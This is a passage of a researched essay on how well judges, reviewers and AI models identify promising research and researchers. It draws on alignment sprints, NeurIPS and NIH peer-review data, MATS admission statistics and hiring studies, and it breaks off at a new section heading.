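In the newest test, reported in *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a threshold the model had set in advance, and ranked them by how much they deserved pursuing. Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors ranked the results by research value.

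The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the experiment the model had written down first. The models' predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but no better than those of a fresh copy of the model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions.

Even with results available, success was hard to define. Four of the experiments tested nearly the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. A sprint judge who rewards teams for confirming their hypotheses would similarly favour those that set easy tests. Kanke's auditors and reviewers were also AI models, so their shared preferences may affect the findings.

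Models do better on a fixed problem with a numerical score. In *TasteVal* (2026), P-Zero Research gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much compute they needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. It could run an experiment, see the score and adjust, whereas judges of a sprint entry have no score for how much the work matters to AI safety.

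### AI judges at a sprint

No published study has tested AI judges on alignment sprint entries, so how well they would work there has to be inferred. A single model could score all 216 entries, which would remove the chance of one entry drawing a harsher judge than another. An organiser would have to show the model each pair of entries in both orders, hide entrants' use of AI as far as possible, and avoid relying on the absolute scores.

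The models might also help with misreadings and unfamiliarity with earlier work, the causes of disagreement that more reading could fix. The only direct evidence is discouraging, but it comes from models that date from 2025 or earlier. When Cooper and colleagues double-checked ratings with AI judgments available, the judgments seemed to add little to what rereading alone achieved.

The drawback is the one Cortes and Lawrence saw in consistent mistakes. If every sprint used the same model, or a fellowship used it to screen applicants, a team that the model rated too low would get a similar rating each time.

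## Whether the chosen work turns out better

A panel can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity if it judges work by the wrong criterion. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees agree because both accept the papers with the most references.

Noise limits validity too, because a score that depends heavily on which judge a team drew can't predict anything very well. Researchers usually test validity by comparing scores with some later measure of success, such as citations. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation they find is

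√R × a × b

Here R is the reliability of the panel's average score, a is the correlation between what the judges look for and the real value of the work, and b is the correlation between real value and the later measure. For three judges with an r of 0.19, √R is 0.64. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, which are guesses, the correlation in the follow-up would be 0.26, and even an unlimited number of judges would raise it only to 0.40. A weak result can come from noisy judges, judges with the wrong priorities, or a bad measure of success.

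Sprint scores that strongly predict publication can also mislead. If sprint judges and conference reviewers both like fluent English, the scores will predict publication for a reason unrelated to the work's value.

### Measures of success

Nobody can yet observe how much a piece of alignment research will reduce the risks from future AI systems, so any follow-up has to use a substitute measure.

Publication is the easiest outcome to count, but acceptance depends on another set of reviewers. When NeurIPS had papers reviewed twice, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Publication also depends on whether the team wants to write a paper. The Colombian drone dataset from the Bogotá hub could help a government even if it is never submitted to a conference.

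Citations are also a flawed measure of how well work turns out. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that scientists mostly cite papers that help them persuade readers, so papers with large positive effects get more citations than equally relevant papers with small or null effects. In AI safety, that would penalise an honest report that a popular method doesn't work. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations don't capture adoption by industry or effects on public policy. A safety paper can also get citations from people who use its method to make models more capable.

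Use by an AI company or a government is closer to what alignment researchers want, but it is rare, and outsiders usually learn of it from the people who did the work. "Use" can also mean anything from a change in how a company trains its models to a mention in a meeting.

### Citations of accepted and rejected papers

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for all the 2014 papers, including those that only one committee had reviewed. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

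Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other venues. The correlation among these 680 was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the near-zero figure to range restriction, since accepted papers nearly all have high scores. A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If the correlation across all submissions is ρ, the correlation within a group chosen by score is

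ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by the standard deviation in the whole pool. For scores on a bell curve, u is about 0.73 for the bottom three-quarters and 0.49 for the top quarter. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted ones.

The actual figure of 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15. So range restriction explains about 40% of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05, and reviewers were probably also somewhat worse at ranking good papers than poor ones. The calculation is rough because decisions didn't follow scores exactly and the 584 papers that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find were probably weaker than the rest.

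If a sprint panel's scores also correlated at 0.29 with the value of the entries, the 13 picks in the worked example with 216 entries would be near the 72nd percentile of value on average. That is still better than a random draw, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier estimate of the 90th percentile, which was for three judges with an r of 0.19 and counted whatever the judges agree on as merit.

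Two other scores predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the quality score did. Citations had a correlation of 0.16 with reviewers' yes-or-no answers on whether a paper could have a major impact, and 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to cite. A sprint that scores clarity, as the biosecurity sprint did, might therefore predict citations fairly well without being any better at finding important work.

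### The dispute over NIH grants

Grant funders have much more data. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants that the same committee scored in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The analysis also controlled for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

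*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that scored in the best 20%. NIH now rarely funds applications outside that range. Scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much the grants produced. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

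The two analyses disagree more about whether the effect matters than about its size. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of 291 is about 44 citations, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. The 1% of variation that Fang and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09. A 15% difference in citations matters to a funder that makes thousands of grants a year, but it is little help in predicting which of two good proposals will do better.

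Range restriction weakens the measured link in both analyses, because neither could include the applications that NIH turned down. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had scores in the best 30%. They give the example of a screening test for trainee pilots. Test scores correlated at 0.64 with passing the course among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

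By the formula above, a correlation of 0.09 among the best fifth of applications implies about 0.19 across all of them, which is still weak. So reviewers can have some skill over the whole range and almost none near the funding line, as Fang and colleagues believe. The true figure could be higher if reviewers are especially good at spotting bad proposals, as data from Erosheva and colleagues suggest they are. Nobody can check this with citations, because unfunded proposals usually lead to no papers.

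Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so recent grants have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for this, which may inflate their correlation. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* avoids the problem by counting articles that received more citations than 90% of others on the same topic from the same year. Across 6,873 heart, lung and blood research grants, it still found a modest association between this count and scores.

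After the review, NIH staff negotiate with applicants. They cut budgets, drop experiments and correct weaknesses, and they change the projects with poor scores most. Lindner and Nakamura argue that reviewers therefore scored projects that nobody carried out as proposed. A sprint entry also changes when it becomes a conference paper after six months of mentoring. If mentors help the weaker projects most, the original scores will look less informative than they were.

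Grants with scores in the best 2% received clearly more citations than the others. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that reviewers may recognise the few outstanding proposals, or that famous researchers may get both good scores and many citations because they are famous. The controls in the larger analysis count against fame as the whole explanation, but they can't rule it out for the very best scores. Fame would be less of a problem with sprint judges who know few of the entrants.

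### Ideas that researchers rated, carried out and rated again

Grant and citation data only cover work that somebody chose to support. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) avoided this by randomly assigning ideas to researchers within the topics each had chosen. The ideas, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were for getting better results from language models through prompting. Reviewers had scored them in an earlier study. The 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Four or five new reviewers scored each paper without knowing where the idea came from.

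| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards, though with so few projects the final differences could be due to chance. Scores fell much more for AI ideas than for human ones, and that difference was statistically significant.

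Individual ideas barely kept their ranking either. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas. With only about 20 ideas in each group, these correlations have a margin of error of 0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate positive link is still possible. Noise in both sets of reviews would also pull the correlations towards zero, even if the first reviewers had good judgment.

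Si and colleagues compared the comments that reviewers wrote in each round. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards they wrote about results, missing baselines and weak experimental design. Early reviewers were excited about one AI idea largely because it included a study with native speakers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an automatic judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized that change. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

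A sprint entry falls between the two rounds. The team has run something, so judges can see whether the method shows any sign of working. But for a single person, 48 hours is much less than 103, and judges still have to imagine the full project. If the result carries over to sprints, judges will overrate ambitious plans whose hard parts nobody has tried. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer models' ideas may hold up better.

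### Predicting which of two ideas works better

The reviewers in that study gave opinions both times. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a stricter test. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, removed the results and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. For each of 45 pairs in language technology, five experts chose independently, taking about nine minutes each.

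The experts' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so they may have had some skill, but probably not much. Even choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers gave only 60% accuracy. The experts did especially badly when the more mathematical method was the one that didn't work.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but this overstates their agreement because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, 75.1% would mean that two experts agreed about 59% of the time, a little more than the 53% for alignment researchers scoring proposals alone. The experts shared some opinions, but those opinions didn't help them choose the right answers.

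Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search the literature. It predicted the outcome correctly for 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than chance at the time. The trained model was also right on 63.6% of 33 comparisons between Si and colleagues' unpublished ideas and their baselines, which is encouraging but could easily be luck with so few cases.

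Later work supports the idea that people or models can learn this skill from outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fairly small models trained on benchmark results predict at least as well as frontier models, though it does not test whether they improve a real shortlist. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 AI experiments. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and new results by 0.27. It also raised the best improvement found with a fixed number of experiments by 15.8%. In some tests, this knowledge helped more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

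Sprint judges rarely get that kind of feedback. A judge who overrates an entry probably never learns how the work turned out, and may judge the next sprint the same way. Alignment research also has fewer clear outcomes to learn from, because researchers can use a benchmark to find out which jailbreak works better but not whether studying jailbreaks was the best use of the team's time.

### What has come out of Apart's sprints

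By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 485 sprint reports and 22 peer-reviewed publications. These totals don't give the share of reports that became papers, because Apart credits the publications to its 105 fellows, and a fellow may publish several papers or work on a project that didn't start at a sprint.

Its best-known result is DarkBench, a benchmark that tests language models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that manipulate users. ICLR chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. According to Apart, the work led the EU AI Office to invite Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, to give technical assistance on testing models for manipulation. Another highlight is *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, a critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests for its models, which Apart's researchers presented to Meta's team at a conference. Apart doesn't say in its funding request whether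 either project began as a sprint entry, or whether such an entry won anything, so the two projects may be evidence about the Fellowship but not about the weekend judging.

Other papers have a clearer link to a sprint. In its funding request for 2024, Apart Research describes a sprint on failures in multi-agent AI systems, which produced 21 entries. Two led to NeurIPS workshop papers, and two contributed to a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which co-organised the sprint. Alex Foote turned a project from an interpretability sprint into a publication at ICLR 2023, as lead author. The 2025 request adds a follow-up to a sprint project that had a paper accepted while its team was in the Fellowship. Apart doesn't say how the judges ranked any of these entries.

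These cases show that a weekend project can become publishable research. Two papers from 21 entries is a respectable rate for work that began as a two-day project, especially if the foundation's report needed the ideas quickly. But an outsider can't tell how well the judges chose without knowing whether the two papers came from the entries they liked best.

### Why winners would look better anyway

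Even if winning entries led to more papers than losing ones, that alone wouldn't show that the judges had chosen well, because winners can get much more help. Apart estimates that it spends about $1,000 per participant on the Studio and about $5,000 on the Fellowship, and that free computing from its partners at least doubles both figures. Fellows also get months of mentoring and project management.

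A made-up example shows how much this could matter. An organiser draws one in five of the 485 entries by lot and mentors those 97 teams. If a fifth of them publish a paper and 1% of the other 388 do, the total is about 23 papers, close to the number that Apart reports. The mentored entries would be 20 times as likely to lead to a paper, even though they were chosen at random.

Grant funding provides a real example. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a study of a competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The two groups had nearly equal scores, so most of the difference probably came from winning. The winners had more resources for later applications, and some of the losers stopped applying.

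The record also leaves out most of the projects. Apart links to its best case studies, as any organisation would when asking for donations, but these don't show how many similar entries failed. It has published no follow-up of the entries that judges ranked in the middle or at the bottom. Some of those teams may have published independently, as many researchers did after NeurIPS rejected their papers.

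Following only the winners, even carefully, or collecting more success stories wouldn't show how well judges identify promising work, because there would still be no comparison group of lower-scoring entries. If scores correlated at 0.30 with later value across all 216 entries of a large sprint, the correlation among the top 13 would be about 0.12. With only 13 projects, the margin of error would be more than 0.5 in either direction, so we could learn almost nothing about the judges from the result.

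### What happens to ordinary hackathon projects

Researchers have followed both winners and losers of general software hackathons. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) covers 592 projects from 73 hackathons held in April and May 2018, excluding online events and some others. The researchers checked six months later whether the teams had kept changing their code on GitHub.

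About 65% of the projects analysed showed no activity after the event, and only about 5% were still active after five months. Never Work in Theory, a site that summarises research on software, describes a similar pattern in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021). Across 11,889 projects from student hackathons in the United States, teams made about 85% of their code changes within the first month.

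Nolte and colleagues weighted prizes by how few there were at each event. Projects that won scarce prizes had much higher odds of continuing during the first six days, about six times as high at the extreme of the scale. They note that prizes may motivate teams, or that good projects may win prizes and would have continued anyway. Among projects that lasted beyond six days, winners were no more likely than others to keep going. Few projects lasted that long, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

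Teams were more likely to continue their projects if they had varied skills, had skills that suited the project, or planned to reach more users. Teams that changed their code very often in the first week were more likely to stop, perhaps because they were polishing a prototype for its own sake. A judge who reads only the finished entry would learn little about these factors.

These hackathons are only loosely comparable to alignment sprints. Most were for students building software, and the researchers measured whether teams kept working, not whether the work had value. A research result can be complete after a weekend, with no code left to update. Sprint winners may also be able to continue their work in the Studio, while most hackathon winners have no similar option.

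Little research has examined whether the work chosen at research hackathons turns out better. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) collects 100,356 hackathon projects from GitHub, of which a classifier marked only 449 as scientific. The paper lists whether scientific hackathon work continues after the event as one question the dataset could help answer.

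## Whether sprints and short tests find good researchers

Even if sprint judges often choose the wrong projects, they may still identify good researchers, because a team can work well on a question that turns out to be unproductive. Apart Research makes a similar case, saying that weekend events let experienced technical people demonstrate their ability without disrupting their careers.

Researchers who study hiring call this kind of test a work sample, because the candidate does part of the job and an assessor scores the result. A sprint is a useful work sample only if performance over 48 hours reflects lasting ability, judges can work out what each member contributed to a team's report, and they can tell the strong participants from the rest.

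### How well work samples predict job performance

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of hiring research found a correlation of 0.54 between work samples and later job performance, and 0.51 for both structured interviews and tests of cognitive ability. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* compares these figures with a recalculation by Sackett and colleagues, which lowered work samples to 0.33 and structured interviews to 0.42. A sprint organiser might therefore learn as much from a structured interview, asking each finalist the same five questions, as from reading the report.

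Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the estimates fell because earlier summaries had adjusted the correlations too far upwards to allow for range restriction. Since experts overcorrected for range restriction, there is reason to be cautious about blaming it for a fellowship's disappointing results.

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If 216 people took a test with that correlation to later performance, the 13 top scorers would later perform, on average, at about the 74th percentile of the group. A sprint probably predicts less well, because employers usually give every candidate the same task and score it with a fixed guide, whereas sprint teams choose their own questions and may arrive with a half-finished idea.

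### What 48 hours can show

A weekend sprint tests how fast people can narrow a question, get an experiment running and write it up. The results also depend on who has the weekend free. Gelves reports that 12 people at the Bogotá hub stayed until 5 a.m. on the last night to finish their submissions, after a day when Colombia held a national election. A participant with small children might have handed in a weaker report for reasons unrelated to research ability.

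Some kinds of ability are hard to see in two days. In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a 2025 online exchange about the MATS fellowship, one mentor recalls a three-month internship spent mostly thinking about AI safety, which produced a few blog posts. The mentor believes it probably led to deeper thinking later, and now looks for fellows who would be happy to spend their time that way. Such people might do badly in a sprint that requires a finished report by the end of a weekend.

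First impressions of new researchers are noisy even without a deadline. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) points out that almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out research ideas, which makes a beginner's research taste hard to judge. It adds that a candidate who has just solved a similar problem will do much better in a coding interview.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers seemed at first and later. The average rating barely changed on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so about a third of the ratings probably moved by more than that. The two strongest performers had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher gave these ratings in retrospect, so hindsight may have made the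 first impressions look more accurate than they were.

### What the MATS data show about admission tests

The most detailed figures on short tests in AI safety come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applications to MATS, the program that also supplied some of the judges for the experiment by Baig and colleagues. The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and is on a website separate from MATS's own, but it evidently uses MATS's application records and mentors' ratings. Its text sometimes contradicts its tables, so the figures here follow the tables. MATS describes similar stages in its guidance for applicants and puts its acceptance rate at about 4 to 7%, but the guidance has no figures on how well each stage predicts performance.

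About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest. For empirical research, the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. About 600 people went on to the mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted.

Applicants to the three previous cohorts had all taken the same commercial coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, one of the 31 parts of the analysis, compares their scores with admission decisions using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful applicant outscored every unsuccessful one. A second part, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*,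 combines the test scores with education, background and, for two of the cohorts, reviewers' scores on qualities such as research independence, and estimates how much of the variation in mentors' later ratings they explain together.

| Cohort | Coding score and admission (AUC) | Coding score and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
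| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

Applicants with high coding scores were clearly more likely to be admitted, but once admitted, they got no better ratings from their mentors. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding score and mentor rating was about −0.09, with a margin of error of ±0.14.

Selection would produce part of this result even if the test had some value. Applicants with weak coding scores usually got in because of other strengths, so among fellows, low coding scores go together with strengths the test doesn't measure. If the admission decision as a whole correlated at 0.5 with later performance, which is a guess, a correlation of −0.09 among fellows would imply about 0.10 across all applicants, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.2. The test would then have some value, but much less than its apparent influence on admission suggests.

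The analysis concludes that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, although its table gives 34% and 26% for two cohorts. Those figures are probably too high, because a regression on fewer than 70 people fits some of the noise. The regression seems to have used nine features for each of these two later cohorts, and nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% and 17% of the variation. The standard adjustment for this lowers the figures to about 24% and 12%, and lowers the figure for cohort 7.0 to zero.

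The analysis calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", which is fair, but 24% and 12% correspond to correlations of 0.49 and 0.34, about as good as the better hiring methods. However, the regression weights were fitted to the ratings themselves and differed from cohort to cohort, so MATS couldn't have used them in advance. The most consistent predictor was reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record. That gives mild support to judging people by work they have already done, although many sprint participants have no publications.

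### A test of research taste and a five-hour engineering task

In 2026, many of the research streams that MATS applicants could join also used a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took it. The test predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant with an AUC of 0.63, almost the same as the composite score (0.62). Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top tier of the test and 12% of those in the bottom tier. The test and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so an organiser could learn something from each.

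These rankings show which applicants the mentors wanted, and no one had yet rated how the chosen fellows performed. The mentors also seem to have known the test results. They ranked only 3 of the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools, even though that group's average score matched the top tier's. So the 0.63 may partly reflect mentors following the test.

Sprint organisers have the same problem and fewer safeguards against it, because entrants work unsupervised all weekend. An excellent report may show what a team can do with AI tools, which some employers would value, but a judge can't tell from it how well the team understands its own experiment.

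One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that it had designed independently of MATS's scoring. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite score and the results of the 87 people who completed the task, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but this could also be due to chance.

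Everyone who took the task had already passed several filters. If MATS had picked 600 of its 2,200 applicants by composite score alone, a true correlation of 0.4 among all applicants would have shrunk to about 0.21 among those 600. That is within the margin of error, and the 87 had passed another filter. The composite is clearly not a strong guide to engineering skill among finalists, but it could still be a decent one among all applicants.

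The composite's AUC for predicting whether a mentor ranked someone drops similarly, from 0.82 across the whole pool to 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. Here the 0.82 is misleading, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor and so couldn't be ranked.

### Mentors' ratings and the halo effect

Most of these comparisons use a mentor's opinion as the measure of a good researcher. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with MATS's mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, depending on the cohort, and attributes this to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences their judgment of each quality.

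Able fellows may also really be good at several things. To distinguish this from a halo effect, MATS would need different people to rate different qualities without seeing one another's scores. A halo effect could easily arise in sprint judging too when one person scores an entry on every criterion, since a clear introduction may raise the marks for rigour and importance.

Mentors chose these fellows, so they have some reason to rate them highly. The fellows' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts, while the selection process changed. In the exchange about MATS, a critic wrote that the typical fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS staff member disputed this, saying that mentors' ratings, placements and coding scores had consistently risen, but agreed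 that more mentors now care mainly about skill in running experiments. So part of the disagreement is about what makes a good researcher, and sprint judges who reward working experiments take a side in it, perhaps without meaning to.

MATS also has reviewers grade a research plan that fellows write during the programme. This is the closest parallel in the data to judging sprint entries, because both involve scoring a short document. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between those grades and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The correlations between the grades and whether a fellow later published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. With 72 to 100 people in each comparison, the margin of error is about 0.2, and the most recent fellows had had only months to publish. Still, reviewers who read a fellow's plan seem to learn little of what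 a mentor learns from working with that fellow for months.

### Two student fellowships

Yale's effective altruism group, which encourages students to do as much good as they can with their careers and donations, checked whether its interviews predicted how involved fellows would become. Interviewers for its introductory fellowship scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities and usually admitted about 15. The organisers later ranked the fellows by involvement, from those who dropped out to those who went on to run the group. Across four rounds in 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

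Each figure has a margin of error of 0.5 or more, and even their average, about −0.05, has a margin of nearly 0.3. Range restriction probably weakened the link too, though less in the spring rounds, when the group admitted most of the 22 people it interviewed. The organisers had noticed that a few people who barely got in became extremely involved, so they decided to admit everyone above a baseline when they had room and to guarantee the rest a later place if they reapplied.

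An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, reports the opposite experience in a comment on Thomas-Walters's post. They couldn't recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth of ratings who then performed in the top tenth. But if ratings were unrelated to performance, only about one participant in 100 would fall into both groups, so organisers could easily go several courses without seeing one.

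The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics assessed fellowship applicants through group discussions, which were also the fellowship's main activity. Scores from these sessions predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions later, while scores for the written application did not. The sample was small, and the group's own facilitators gave both sets of scores. The result still fits the idea behind work samples, that a test predicts best when it resembles the job. By that reasoning, sprints should be better at finding people who can run quick experiments than at finding people who can choose a research programme and stick with it for three years.

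### Crediting one person for a team's report

Sprint judges score reports, and most reports have several authors. The announcement of an AI and democracy sprint, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, invited teams of one to five people to submit a single PDF. The Bogotá hub had 2.3 people per entry, and the two Mexican hubs had 3.4.

Suppose a report is exactly as good as the average ability of its authors, and that people join teams at random. The correlation between one member's ability and the quality of the report is then

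1 / √n

for a team of n people, or 0.58 for a team of three. Judges add their own errors. With three judges and a single-reviewer agreement of 0.19, an entry's score correlates at 0.64 with its merit, and so at only 0.37 with the ability of any one author. That is before allowing for how poorly a weekend represents a career.

Strong participants often team up. If teammates' abilities correlate at 0.3, the correlation between a team's score and a member's ability rises from 0.37 to 0.47. Averaging a person's scores over three sprints, with different teammates each time, would raise it from 0.37 to about 0.57. Organisers could also ask each author separately what they did and why, or collect notes from the mentors who watched the teams work. Entries with one author, such as the winning Colombian study of bias in a model's reasoning, avoid the problem of separating teammates' contributions.

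### Placements and what people would have done otherwise

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, up from 26 earlier that year. Apart says a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR, which evaluates AI models, largely because of a sprint that METR and Apart held together in March 2024. It also reports that an IT professional with no AI experience went on to lead safety research at a company, write five papers and win $90,000 in grants. Another former fellow estimates that the Fellowship sped up their career by 1.5 to 2 years.

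Thirty placements amount to 0.6% of Apart's 5,000 sprint participants or 29% of its 105 fellows, depending on which group is counted. Apart's funding request doesn't define a placement or state how judges had scored these people's entries. The true number of placements may be higher, because Apart kept little data on participants at local sites.

METR's decision to hire the entrepreneur is good evidence of the entrepreneur's ability, since METR had its own reasons to choose carefully. It is weaker evidence that the sprint's judging was reliable, because METR co-organised the sprint and could have noticed the entrepreneur's work whatever score it received. Sprints may help employers and researchers find each other even if the prizes mostly reflect chance.

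Another difficulty is that these people might have found similar jobs anyway. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including Apart and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. The programmes that address the question ask participants what they might have done otherwise. When MATS asked its 2023 fellows, 50% said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said a job at a tech company (they could choose more than one). Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that programmes like MATS may be reporting how well they select people as the effect of their training.

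MATS staff replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. In an alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Both sides could be right, since a programme can pick people who would have succeeded anyway and still help them publish sooner.

Sprint judges can therefore be right about someone even if the sprint changed nothing. Being selected also helps people. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 30 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with strengthening their résumé and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A sprint prize can also go on a CV, though it probably helps less.

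### People without credentials

Sprints could be most useful for finding people whom other filters miss. MATS advises applicants to build a visible record of research and get credible references. According to the unsigned analysis, references from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to being ranked by a mentor, but they did little or nothing to help predict how fellows would perform. Few newcomers in Bogotá or Mérida know anyone who could write such a reference.

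*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* found that in economics PhD admissions, test scores and referees' assessments both correlated with later getting a job at a top department. An undergraduate degree from one of the most prestigious American universities had a larger effect than either. This could reflect ability that the scores don't measure, better connections, or employers who favor famous universities.

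At a sprint, people without those advantages can produce something that others can examine. Of the 13 people at the Bogotá hub who answered a survey before the event, only two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field. The hub's 11 entries received 4 of the event's 13 prizes and honourable mentions. This shows that near-beginners can produce reports that a panel ranks above most of the others. It doesn't show that the hub found future researchers, because Gelves had already screened the applicants, mentors were available all weekend, and the judges' choices are noisy. Apart had also not yet decided whom to invite further when Gelves wrote about the event.

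Whatever the panel thought of an entry, anyone who might hire or mentor its authors can also read the report, run the code and ask them about it. That gives better evidence than a prize, especially about one member of a team of three. But most employers will look only at entries that someone has pointed out to them, and Apart's public announcement covered 13 of the 216 entries.

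## What noisy judging implies for talent, money and attention

Sprint judges can probably discard weak entries, but they have trouble ranking good ones. How much that matters depends on what follows the ranking. Critics of grant funding have long worried that early luck can grow into a large difference between careers, and the same argument applies to sprints. Organisers give prizes and follow-up to a short list, even though judges can't reliably separate entries near the cut-off. The people on the list become more visible, which brings them more support. After a few years, others may mistake the effects of that early luck for ability.

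### How far luck grows

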